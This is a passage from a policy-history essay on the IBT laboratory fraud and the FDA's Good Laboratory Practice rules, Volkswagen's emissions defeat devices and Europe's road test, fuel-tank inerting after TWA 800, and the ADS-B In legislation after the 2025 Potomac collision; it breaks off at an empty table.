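The most serious charge concerned TCC, a germ-killing ingredient that IBT tested for Monsanto. IBT's pathologist and another hired by Monsanto both saw damage to the testes of rats on the lowest dose. Regulators look for a dose that does no harm and set the safe limit well below it, and a study has not found such a dose if even the lowest one does damage. IBT stated in its report that its pathologist could not tell these rats from the controls. One of the accused, Paul Wright, had run rat toxicology at IBT before moving to Monsanto as its manager of toxicology. An assistant at IBT, Philip Smith, later testified that he had watched Wright make up body weights to fill gaps in the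 records of another Monsanto study.

TCC was in all the big brands of deodorant soap. When Kennedy asked whether millions of Americans were using it, Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, replied, "All those who wash, as far as we know." He and Gross complained that they no longer had good evidence on whether TCC or Naprosyn was harmful. Neither said that either product had hurt anyone.

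The FDA could do little about it. Officials agreed that they would not have approved Naprosyn if they had known about the study, but they could not take the drug off the market without a long hearing process, and Syntex kept selling it. They also had no legal power to make IBT list its studies. IBT's lawyers would release only studies that clients had already submitted to the government, and the company was asking the clients one at a time. By late February 1977, IBT had sent the FDA lists for about 15 firms.

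### Rules before the trial

The IBT convictions came after GLP, so they could not have led to it, though people often say they did. The FDA published its draft rules on 19 November 1976, according to its account in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984). It issued the final rules on 22 December 1978, effective 20 June 1979. The grand jury indicted the four men in 1981, and their trial began in April 1983. According to Judge Cudahy's appeal ruling, the trial lasted six months and produced more than 17,000 pages of transcript. The court convicted three of the four, including Wright.

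Inspectors had found IBT's faults before the draft rules came out. By then, the Searle case had already led Schmidt to look at the rest of the industry. IBT's faults showed that Searle was not an isolated case, and they probably made the rules harder to oppose. The rules needed no new statute. Congress helped mainly with money, giving the FDA about $16 million, by Gross's account, to hire and train more investigators.

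IBT had a more direct influence on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had registered pesticides based on IBT's studies and then had to have many of them retested. EPA (1983) announced its own GLP rules on 1 November, eleven days after the date it gives for the verdict, but it had proposed them while the accusations were still unproven.

Other countries also adopted GLP. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, approved similar principles in 1981, and its members agreed to accept one another's safety data from studies that followed them. According to Contract Pharma, terms such as "raw data" and "study director" have the same meaning in the OECD and American versions. According to a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs, the agreement saves 309 million euros a year in testing costs. Even if that figure is too high,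 a company that can use one study in many countries has a good reason to support the rules.

### What GLP requires

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) contains the amended rules. Their main requirements correspond closely to the problems the inspectors had found.

| Requirement | A practice it makes harder |
|---|---|
| A written protocol, which the sponsor approves before the study starts | Searle wrote one protocol after the study had begun |
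| One study director, responsible for the whole study | A laboratory working for Searle skipped many of the tissue examinations in the plan |
| A quality assurance unit, independent of the study | IBT reported on a group of mice that did not exist |
| Raw data that staff sign and date, with corrections that leave the original entry readable | IBT filled gaps with invented weights, and somebody at Searle changed tumor diagnoses |
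| An archive of specimens and records | IBT misreported what its pathologist had seen in the TCC rats |
| Government inspections, and the power to disqualify a laboratory | IBT withheld its list of studies |

The quality assurance unit inspects a study while it is under way, reports problems to management and the study director, and compares the final report with the raw data. Its members need not do this full time, and a scientist who works on one study may check another. The unit also keeps a master schedule of the laboratory's studies, so an FDA inspector can now see the kind of list that IBT held back.

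This kind of internal check depends on honest managers. The indictment charged that IBT audited the two mouse studies in April 1976, found that the reports were false, and hid the result from its client until July 1977. The FDA also decided not to routinely review what quality assurance units find. This may encourage the units' members to be frank, but it means that mainly managers read their findings.

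The archive and the government inspections are therefore essential. To invent a control group today, a laboratory would also have to forge feed records, months of weighings and the tissue samples. This would involve more people, and an inspector could discover the fraud years later from any one of these items.

The rules apply only to the laboratory. They would not stop a product from behaving differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars later did.

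### Borrowed from the factory

The FDA had precedents for much of GLP. Since 1963 it had required drug factories to follow written procedures and keep records of every batch. It proposed a stricter version of those rules in February 1976 and made it final in September 1978. A drug factory had to have a quality control unit with authority to reject a bad batch, which GLP's quality assurance unit closely resembles. The National Cancer Institute's checks on raw data were another precedent.

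In January 1976 Searle's chief executive, Daniel Searle, called his company's failings "essentially systems problems" and proposed better controls on how staff collected, verified and stored data. Kennedy thought this missed the point, since Schmidt had called the problems scientific ones. Searle's answer was self-serving, but ten months later the FDA proposed rules that consisted largely of such controls.

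By the working test of readiness, GLP had a written model that others could follow, but it lacked direct evidence because nobody had compared toxicity studies done with and without such controls. It was also short of people. The FDA ran 17 courses to train inspectors, and its inventory eventually covered 475 laboratories, 72 of them at American universities. The agency began inspecting in 1976, which let it try the draft rules in working laboratories before making them final. It also took comments for 120 days. POGO, a watchdog group, notes that about half came from manufacturers and private laboratories, and that the FDA answered the comments in a preamble of 253 numbered items. The rules went from draft to final in 25 months, whereas the FDA took almost seven years after the 1962 drug law to publish its first definition of a well-controlled trial.

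In the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), the president of a large contract laboratory estimates that the price of a long-term rat study had risen from $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and attributes half of the increase to GLP. By his estimate, GLP added about $85,000, more than the entire study used to cost. He had an interest in explaining high prices to his customers, and the FDA had made no estimate of its own.

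Nelson's long-standing proposal for a federal agency to test drugs in place of their manufacturers also failed. He raised it again at the Searle hearing, which seemed to offer the policy window he needed, but it required a new law, a new agency and a large budget. The FDA could instead write GLP under powers it already had and leave the testing with industry.

By the autumn of 1982 the FDA had evaluated 710 inspection reports. It found few or no substantial departures from the rules in 72 per cent, minor to significant ones in 23 per cent, and major ones in 4 per cent. The agency concluded that the faults of the early 1970s had been "the exception rather than the rule" and proposed to loosen 36 provisions. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) made the changes final, mainly to reduce paperwork.

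The figures are good evidence that laboratories could follow the rules, but they are of little use for judging earlier years, because nearly all the inspections took place after laboratories knew the FDA was coming. IBT was also a large exception, since it did more than a third of the private testing in the country.

### Good records of a bad study

The most common criticism of GLP is that it certifies a study's records, not its design. A laboratory can follow every rule and still use too few animals, or a species that does not react to the chemical. For example, a perfectly documented study of thalidomide in ordinary rats could find no birth defects.

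Defenders accept this but reply that GLP was never meant to judge study design. Regulators do that separately, through guidelines for each type of test and their own reviewers, who need accurate records to see what the laboratory did. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats the GLP label as a general mark of quality.

Critics also object that the company still chooses and pays the laboratory. Before the scandal, IBT's draft report on a PCB, one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals, called it "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto official asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra agreed. When another PCB study came out worse than Monsanto had hoped, the company had some of the work repeated with purer samples. GLP does not forbid a client to comment on a draft or order a second study. It does preserve the raw data, so a regulator can check a report's wording against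 the tumor counts, but only if someone is suspicious enough to look.

In 2016 the FDA proposed to extend GLP into what it called a complete quality system, which would have given sponsors more duties. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2017) replied that this would not improve the studies and would blur the study director's role as the "single point of control". BIO represents the sponsors, but its point is reasonable, because a client with more duties inside a study also has more opportunities to influence it. Nelson's plan would have dealt with the conflict of interest directly. However, taxpayers or an industry levy would have had to fund thousands of studies, and government laboratories can also do careless work.

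The effect on academic research is harder to defend. In 1979 the FDA told universities that they must meet the same standard as industry when they test products for a sponsor. It exempted independent researchers who publish their own studies, but allowed a company to use such a study in an application if the company could show that the work was sound. This arrangement is lopsided because a company has reason to vouch for an independent study only if it found the company's product safe.

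In 2008 the problem became a public dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. An FDA draft assessment relied mainly on two large, industry-funded GLP studies and gave little weight to many university studies that had reported effects at lower doses. The agency's science advisers criticized how it had chosen the evidence. Defenders of the choice pointed out that many of the academic studies were small and that regulators could not inspect their raw data. These weaknesses matter, given the history of Searle and IBT. But replication by several independent laboratories is also a check on error and fraud, and GLP does not require it.

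## Volkswagen's emissions cheating and on-road testing

On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm health. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 such cars in the United States, and Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide. Unlike the laboratories that made up results in the toxicology scandals of the 1970s, the emissions laboratories accurately reported their results, but these did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

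An obvious remedy is to measure a car's exhaust while it drives on ordinary roads. The instruments already existed, and the European Union had been working on an official road test since 2011.

### A test that software can recognize

In a laboratory test, technicians drive a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while they analyze the exhaust. The European schedule dated from 1990. It took 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometers at an average of 34 kilometers an hour, and the temperature was preset. Few real journeys match those conditions, so software can easily detect when a car is being tested.

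Manufacturers had reasons to turn emissions controls down. A lean NOx trap stores nitrogen oxides in a catalyst and burns extra fuel to clean it, while selective catalytic reduction uses a urea solution that has to be refilled. European and American law both banned "defeat devices", which weaken the controls in normal driving, but allowed exceptions, for instance to protect the engine.

The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common practice. Some manufacturers switched off emission controls when the air was colder than 17°C, just below the official test's temperature range. Others weakened them after the engine had run for about the length of the test. Nearly all said they were using the legal exceptions, but according to the report, the temperature cut-offs were rarely justified.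 The vast majority of diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

### Taking the instruments on the road

A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) consists of gas analyzers and a flow meter that engineers attach to a car's exhaust. The analyzers measure the concentration of each gas, and the flow meter measures how much exhaust comes out. Engineers use both measurements to calculate the mass of each pollutant, divide it by the distance driven, and compare the result with the legal limit.

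The method grew partly out of an earlier scandal. In 1998 American regulators found defeat devices in trucks, and six engine manufacturers reached settlements with the government. The manufacturers then hired West Virginia University to evaluate the available technology and propose a mobile system for testing trucks in use.

The early equipment was too bulky for cars. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service, began testing cars with portable systems in 2007 and published a full report in 2011. The report covered 12 cars, six of them diesels, driven over four routes. Diesel NOx emissions averaged two to four times the limit and reached 14 times the limit over some stretches.

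The Joint Research Centre's *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, which the Centre released after the scandal, lists three Volkswagen diesels among the 15 cars tested by 2013. The Centre had rented most of the cars to test the measurement method, not to check whether manufacturers were breaking the law. But in April 2012, its staff emailed the Commission's industry department about a diesel that met the limits only between 20 and 30°C. An official there called it "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", but nobody followed it up.

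The old laboratory test was so undemanding that experts expected cars to emit more pollution on the road. This gave them an innocent explanation for the difference between laboratory and road emissions, and according to the inquiry, no European authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015.

### Three cars in California

The study that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, to convince European legislators that diesels could achieve low NOx emissions, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University center that did the work. American limits were stricter than European ones, so diesels sold in the United States seemed a good example. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the center proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

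*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars on five routes: a highway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the city streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams a mile, or about 43 milligrams a kilometer.

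| Car | NOx control | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lean NOx trap | 22 mg/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea system | 16 mg/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea system | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The engineers also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the legal limit, but stayed within it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometers an hour.

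The engineers had checked the cars for faults and started the road tests with warm engines, when emissions should be low. Car A emitted up to 90 per cent more NOx while it cleaned its soot filter, but that increase is too small to explain a factor of 15. The laboratory results showed that the controls on A and B worked. Car C showed that a diesel could stay within the limit in most ordinary driving.

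Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalizing from three cars. ICCT (2014) soon published a larger set of results, from 15 cars and 97 trips. But regulators could start questioning one company without a representative sample. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a defeat device.

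Portable testing therefore helped cause the scandal that later sped up its adoption. The Joint Research Centre had similar results earlier but could not act on them. In Europe, national authorities approved cars, and they relied on testing firms that the manufacturers paid. In the United States, the EPA set the limits, approved the cars and was responsible for air quality.

### Europe's road test before the scandal

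The European limits that Volkswagen's newer cars had to meet came from a 2007 law. Legislators already knew that the laboratory test was unrealistic, but did not want to delay limits on soot until a better test was ready. They told the Commission to keep the test under review and suggested portable instruments in the law's preamble.

In November 2010, a Commission workshop concluded that a road test should be ready for adoption by the end of 2012. The Commission set up a working group in January 2011. The group planned to choose a method by February 2012 but took a year longer to settle on PEMS. By then the Commission had put off binding road limits until 2017, saying manufacturers needed time to redesign their diesels. The new laboratory limit of 80 milligrams a kilometer would start to apply three years earlier, in 2014.

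The first part of the road-test rules, which set out the procedure, was complete in November 2014. Several governments kept it from getting a majority in March 2015, but the committee of national representatives approved it on 19 May, four months before the scandal broke. It did not yet limit what a car could emit on the road, though work on the limits had begun that February.

Some of the delay had technical causes. Early portable systems were inaccurate, and engineers had to agree on how to compare trips made in different traffic and weather. By 2011 the method had good evidence behind it but lacked a written procedure that different testers could follow. The inquiry also blamed political priorities and pressure from the industry. More than half of the working group's participants came from car manufacturers and other automotive companies, and they kept reopening settled questions.

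Public pressure was weak, although the harm was large. The inquiry cites an estimate that nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in the EU in 2012. As with American road deaths before 1966, no single event drew attention to them.

Bieńkowska (2016), in *Questions to Elzbieta Bieńkowska, Commissioner for Industry and Entrepreneurship*, told the inquiry that after the scandal she had brought forward the vote on the limits. The committee approved them on 28 October 2015, forty days after the EPA's announcement. The limits would apply to new models from September 2017, the year the Commission had proposed in 2012. The scandal therefore probably prevented another delay, but it did not make the road test start earlier than planned.

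### How far above the limit

A road test never gives exactly the same result twice, because traffic, weather and driving vary, and portable instruments are less accurate than those in a laboratory. Inconsistent crash-test dummies had held up the American airbag rule in 1972 for a similar reason. European officials dealt with the problem by adding a margin. They multiplied the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor":

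permitted NOx on the road = 80 mg/km × conformity factor

With a factor of 2.1, a car may emit 168 milligrams a kilometer and still pass.

| Stage | Factor | Permitted NOx (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, first stage | 1.6 | 128 |
| Commission's draft, second stage | 1.2 | 96 |
| Adopted in October 2015, for new models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Adopted in October 2015, for new models from January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 |
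| Revision of the second stage before it took effect | 1.43 | 114.4 |

The Joint Research Centre put the maximum extra error of the instruments at 30 per cent. A car emitting 80 milligrams could therefore show 104, so instrument error alone would justify a factor of about 1.3. Bieńkowska argued that the margin also had to cover natural variation between trips, and that the Commission's analysis had supported a factor between 1.6 and 2.2 for the first stage. But trips would vary as much in 2020 as in 2017, and instrument error was too small to explain the drop from 2.1 to 1.5. The higher first factor mainly gave manufacturers more time. Most of the experts who spoke to the inquiry considered it unnecessarily high, because many cars already in production could have met a factor of about 1.5.

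Eleven governments, including those of France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, had opposed the Commission's lower figures, though the inquiry found that some of them took a different position in public. The Commission needed a qualified majority of governments to pass the rules, and it chose to accept a weaker limit quickly. That was defensible, since diesels were emitting an average of about 400 milligrams a kilometer on the road and even a limit of 168 would cut this by more than half. But Volkswagen was still in the news and the industry's reputation was at its lowest, so if a stricter limit couldn't pass then, it was unlikely to pass later. During the bargaining, road testing itself was no longer in dispute, and the industry's allies concentrated on the limit.

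Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had in effect changed a limit that only legislators could change. According to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*, the Commission appealed in February 2019 and also proposed legislation to restore the factors of 2.1 and 1.43. The environmental campaign group T&E (2019) demanded that the EU abolish the factor, arguing that manufacturers' own data showed most new cars already met 80 milligrams without it. In 2022 the EU's highest court dismissed the cities' case because they had no standing, without deciding whether the factors were lawful. The EU has since cut the factor to 1.1, which permits 88 milligrams, for new models from September 2023.

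### Checks on cars already sold

European authorities used to focus on approving prototypes and did little testing of the cars people bought. The Commission had begun preparing a reform before 2014. After the scandal, Bieńkowska ordered a tougher version, which the Commission proposed in January 2016 and legislators passed in 2018.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the Commission's new powers to test cars, order recalls, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a vehicle. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and a fifth of those tests must cover exhaust emissions. The auditors calculate that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations a year, would have to check the exhaust of only three cars. The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models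 a year.

Checks on cars already on sale matter because manufacturers can design cars to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The official road test excludes temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving, so a car could pass and still pollute heavily in those conditions. A tester who buys or rents a car after it goes on sale can choose conditions its designers did not expect. The EPA adopted this approach without waiting for a new law, announcing on 25 September 2015 that it would screen cars for defeat devices. In January 2017 the European Commission advised national authorities to vary the standard test unpredictably for the same reason.

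The United States and the EU differed more in their penalties than in their rules. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion. By early 2019, no EU government had penalized a manufacturer for breaking the vehicle approval rules, although some had collected fines under other laws.

### Emissions since the road test

New diesels became much cleaner. By November 2018, 463 diesel types on sale in Germany had passed the road test, meaning they emitted no more than 168 milligrams per kilometer. The auditors compare this with road averages of about 800 for cars built to the previous European standard and 450 for early cars built to the current one, and attribute the improvement to better exhaust treatment. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement because it sets results from an official test against averages from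 independent measurements, but that can't explain such a large difference.

The road test did not reduce emissions from cars already on the road. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million of them, mostly for a software update. Automobile clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine recalled cars and found that NOx emissions had fallen by an average of 25 per cent. On a simulated highway drive, the cars still averaged about 590 milligrams a kilometer, more than three times the 180-milligram limit for these older models. American regulators had made Volkswagen bring its cars within approved limits or take them off the road, which cost more per car but dealt with the pollution directly.

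## TWA Flight 800 and the 2025 Potomac collision

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island twelve minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Airlines had no practical way to prevent that kind of explosion at the time, and the FAA took twelve years to require preventive measures. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. A suitable warning device already existed, and the NTSB had been recommending it since 2008. Nearly two years after the collision, Congress had not required it.

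### An almost empty tank

The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and investigated the TWA explosion for sixteen months. The NTSB took four years and concluded that fuel vapor in the center tank, between the wings, had ignited. Investigators could not be certain of the cause, but a short circuit had most likely sent too much voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring. The tank contained only about 50 gallons of fuel. Air-conditioning units underneath it had been running while the plane waited at the gate, and their heat had turned some of the fuel into vapor.

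Before the TWA Flight 800 disaster, regulators assumed that the vapor in a fuel tank might be flammable at any time and relied on keeping sparks out. In December 1996 the NTSB asked the FAA to deal with the vapor too. One suggestion was inerting, which means pumping nitrogen into the space above the fuel until there is too little oxygen for a flame to spread.

Some military aircraft already had systems for inerting their fuel tanks, and the FAA had flown a liquid nitrogen system on a DC-9 in the early 1970s. But the military systems were heavy and complicated because they had to protect tanks from enemy fire. After the accident, two advisory committees, drawn largely from the industry, studied inerting for airliners and advised against it. The second estimated that it would cost well over ten billion dollars, far more than the expected benefit of preventing a rare kind of accident.

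### A less perfect system

Engineers at the FAA's technical center near Atlantic City then questioned how much protection an airliner needed. Air is 21 per cent oxygen, and military designers aimed to reduce that to 9 per cent in fuel tanks. The FAA's tests showed that about 12 per cent was low enough at sea level to prevent an explosion from the kinds of ignition that might occur in an airliner.

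That small change saves a lot of nitrogen. Suppose that a system supplies gas containing 5 per cent oxygen, and that it mixes evenly with the air in the tank. After *n* tank volumes of gas have flowed through, the oxygen left is:

oxygen (%) = 5 + 16 × e^(−*n*)

Reaching 9 per cent takes about 1.4 tank volumes, while reaching 12 per cent takes about 0.8, or 40 per cent less gas.

The engineers also gave up on protecting every tank all the time. Their system served only the center tank, and it needed no backup because an airliner could fly for a while with it out of order. It took compressed air the engines already supplied and passed it through bundles of hollow fibers. Oxygen escapes through the fiber walls faster than nitrogen, so the gas leaving the far end is mostly nitrogen. The FAA demonstrated a prototype in 2002 and flew the system on an Airbus A320 and a NASA 747 the next year.

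The FAA proposed a rule in 2005 and issued it in July 2008. The rule limits the share of time a fuel tank may be flammable and lets manufacturers choose the equipment, though most use nitrogen. It applied to new airliners from 2010 and gave airlines nine years to refit about 2,730 existing ones. The FAA estimated the cost at $92,000 to $311,000 a plane, so refitting all the existing planes would cost at most about $850 million.

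### Twelve years without a window

Fuel-tank safety remained on the policy agenda after news coverage faded, even though, on Kingdon's account, the lack of a workable solution in 1996 should have closed the policy window for good. This was partly because the NTSB put preventing fuel-tank explosions on its list of most wanted safety improvements and kept it there until the rule came out. The FAA also had its own laboratory, which could keep working on the problem after the advisory committees had given up.

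In March 2001 the center fuel tank of a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded at a gate in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. A similar explosion on a 737 in Manila had killed eight people in 1990. Three such explosions in eleven years made it hard to treat TWA 800 as an isolated accident. The FAA also ordered manufacturers to search their tank systems for possible ignition sources, and the manufacturers found more than the agency had expected. These findings undermined the old policy, which relied on keeping sparks out of the tanks.

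It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but the fall in cost was probably necessary. The NTSB's argument was much the same in 2001 as in 2008, but by 2008 a cheaper system existed. The government had paid to develop that system because of the accident. Industry already used hollow-fiber membranes to make nitrogen, so somebody might eventually have adapted them for airliners, but before 1996 neither airlines nor manufacturers had much reason to try.

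### Two aircraft at 278 feet

The helicopter in the 2025 collision, a Black Hawk with three people on board, was flying south along the Potomac at night on a published helicopter route. The jet, American Airlines Flight 5342 from Wichita, had 64 people on board and was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was one of five planes approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot said he could see it and asked to keep clear of it by sight, and the controller approved.

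The controller asked again twenty seconds before the collision, then told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as the controller spoke, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) mainly blames the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The FAA had plenty of data about the danger. From October 2021 to December 2024, planes and helicopters near the airport came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically an average of 390 times a month. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the warning signs.

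The jet had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that Congress had required after Cerritos. About 20 seconds before impact, it announced "Traffic, traffic". It gave no instruction to climb, because TCAS suppresses such instructions below 900 feet during descent. Its designers chose that limit partly because planes waiting on the ground were triggering instructions in planes about to land. Modern transponders can report whether a plane is on the ground, but the limit had not been lowered.

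### What ADS-B In would have added

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) has two parts. With ADS-B Out, an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. The FAA has required this in most controlled airspace since January 2020. The FAA does not require ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows their positions to the pilots.

Unlike TCAS, ADS-B In can show which way each aircraft is heading, and some versions speak the aircraft's position aloud. But it does not tell pilots how to maneuver. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses both transponder replies and ADS-B broadcasts.

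| | TCAS II | ADS-B In with spoken alerts | ACAS X for airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of positions | Transponder replies | GPS broadcasts | Both |
| Tells pilots to climb or descend | Yes, except near the ground | No | Yes, except near the ground |
| Available for the type of jet in the collision | Yes | No | No |

The NTSB simulated the accident with ADS-B In on the jet. The pilots would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and a second alert at 35 seconds. They would have known where to look well before TCAS alerted them, and would have had much more time to respond. They might still not have avoided the helicopter, because they were busy, it was dark, and they would have had to find it and decide what to do.

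The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out. The Army allowed its crew to fly without it, and the transponder was set up incorrectly, so it would not have worked anyway. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, although many politicians treated it as the central issue. Radar was tracking the helicopter, and ground stations can relay radar positions to planes that have ADS-B In. The jet did not have ADS-B In, so it could not have received either a relayed position or a direct broadcast from the helicopter.

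The helicopter's pilots did have tablets that could display ADS-B traffic. In another simulation, a tablet gave an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots would normally have strapped the tablets to their thighs, and could not have heard the alert over the noise. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, uses this kind of problem to argue for equipment built into the cockpit.

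### Seventeen years of recommendations

In October 2007 the FAA proposed to require ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In, which it said was not needed for safety or efficiency. The NTSB replied in February 2008 that ADS-B In would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require ADS-B In by 2020 in congested airspace. The FAA planned to finish the rule in 2022, but Congress repealed the order in 2018, before the agency had proposed a rule.

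In 2021, after two sightseeing planes had collided in Alaska, the NTSB tried again, asking the FAA to require ADS-B In on air tours and other small commercial flights. The FAA refused in 2023 and again on 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the Potomac collision. At the NTSB's hearing on the collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever it required ADS-B Out.

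ADS-B In was mostly ready by then. A committee had finished technical standards in 2014, and American Airlines had equipped more than 300 of its Airbus A321s. The technology was further along than TCAS had been in 1986, when nobody had built complete production units. But manufacturers had no certified version for the CRJ700, the type of jet in the collision, which meant many regional airlines could not simply have bought it.

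Cost was also in dispute. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy has said that American paid about $50,000 a plane and that private pilots can buy a portable receiver for about $400. The device seems affordable at those prices, but they exclude the cost of developing and certifying a version for aircraft that don't have one.

### One vote short

In October 2025, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed on the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by 2031 and end most military exemptions from ADS-B Out. The Senate passed the bill unanimously that December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Set to Take Up Cruz, Cantwell's ROTOR Act*.

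House leaders brought the bill up in February 2026 under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), 264 members voted for it and 133 against. The bill fell one vote short. Republicans cast 132 of the votes against. The Washington Examiner's *House passes aviation bill aimed at preventing repeat of Potomac midair collision* (2026) reports that two committee chairmen, Sam Graves of Transportation and Mike Rogers of Armed Services, led the opposition. They were sponsoring a rival bill, the ALERT Act.

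The military objected mainly on grounds of secrecy. ADS-B Out is largely unencrypted, and anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow an aircraft that uses it. A 2018 agreement with the FAA had exempted certain military aircraft, and Congress then wrote an exemption into law. ROTOR would have repealed that exemption and let the FAA excuse only "sensitive government missions".

Secrecy is a reasonable concern for some flights, but it was a weak one for this helicopter, which was on a training flight. The NTSB found that public websites could show part of its track anyway, because ground stations can locate an aircraft from its transponder signals. Secrecy is also no argument against ADS-B In, since receiving other aircraft's signals does not reveal one's own position.

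Graves and Rogers strengthened their bill after the February vote. The House Transportation Committee approved its part of the amended bill 62–0, according to AIN's *Safety Bill Takes Step Forward in House with ADS-B In Requirements* (2026), and the House passed the bill 396–10 on 14 April. DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026) explains that the bill would require ADS-B In and collision-prevention technology by the end of 2031 on almost all aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out. It would accept portable units in private planes, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act*.

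Industry groups backed ALERT, but key senators and the victims' families wanted it stronger (Office of Rep. Sharice Davids, *Kan. lawmakers help House pass aviation safety bill*, 2026). According to Roll Call, ALERT would give the FAA more freedom to set the standards and the military more exemptions. In July the NTSB pressed Congress to reconcile the two bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026).

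In October the Army released its own investigation, which it had finished in May. The lead investigator recommended ADS-B In receivers for Army flights over heavily built-up areas, and ADS-B Out around Washington and near the busiest airports. These recommendations did not go as far as ROTOR and were not the Defense Department's official position, but they made the military's case harder to defend.

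On 17 November the leaders of the two transportation committees announced an agreement in principle. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the deal would require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already need ADS-B Out. Negotiators, including the armed services committees, were still working out the rules for military aircraft.

Congress passed its law within sixteen months of the Cerritos collision. After the Potomac collision, the device was similarly well developed, the disaster was recent, the families were organized, and nearly everyone in Congress supported some version of the requirement. A small group of opponents could still delay the requirement because they ran the committees in charge and the bill's supporters needed two-thirds of the House. One benefit of the delay was that ALERT's collision-prevention requirement goes further than ADS-B In alone.

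### The call for ACAS X

The NTSB (2026) also asked the FAA to replace TCAS with ACAS X by requiring it on new airliners and having airlines refit existing ones. FAA studies had found that the airplane version of ACAS X improves safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and gives 65 per cent fewer alerts.

In its present form, ACAS X would not have told the jet's pilots to climb, because it suppresses instructions at the same low altitudes as TCAS. In simulations of the accident, it gave only a traffic warning, about eight seconds earlier than TCAS had. When the NTSB simulated ACAS X with instructions allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to determine whether lowering the limits would be safe, and to require the change if so. This caution is reasonable because false instructions close to the ground could be dangerous.

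ACAS X is much less ready than ADS-B In. A standard for the airplane version has existed since 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe. By the time of the NTSB's report, nobody had put one into service, and the helicopter version did not yet have a final standard. In simulations, the helicopter version cut the risk by more than half, and the NTSB wants it on every helicopter near the busiest airports once its standard is published.

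### The law in December 2026

The FAA made some changes without Congress. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened. According to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026), controllers may also no longer rely only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. These measures address what the NTSB called the main causes more directly than either bill's equipment rules do, and they took effect much sooner.

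| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
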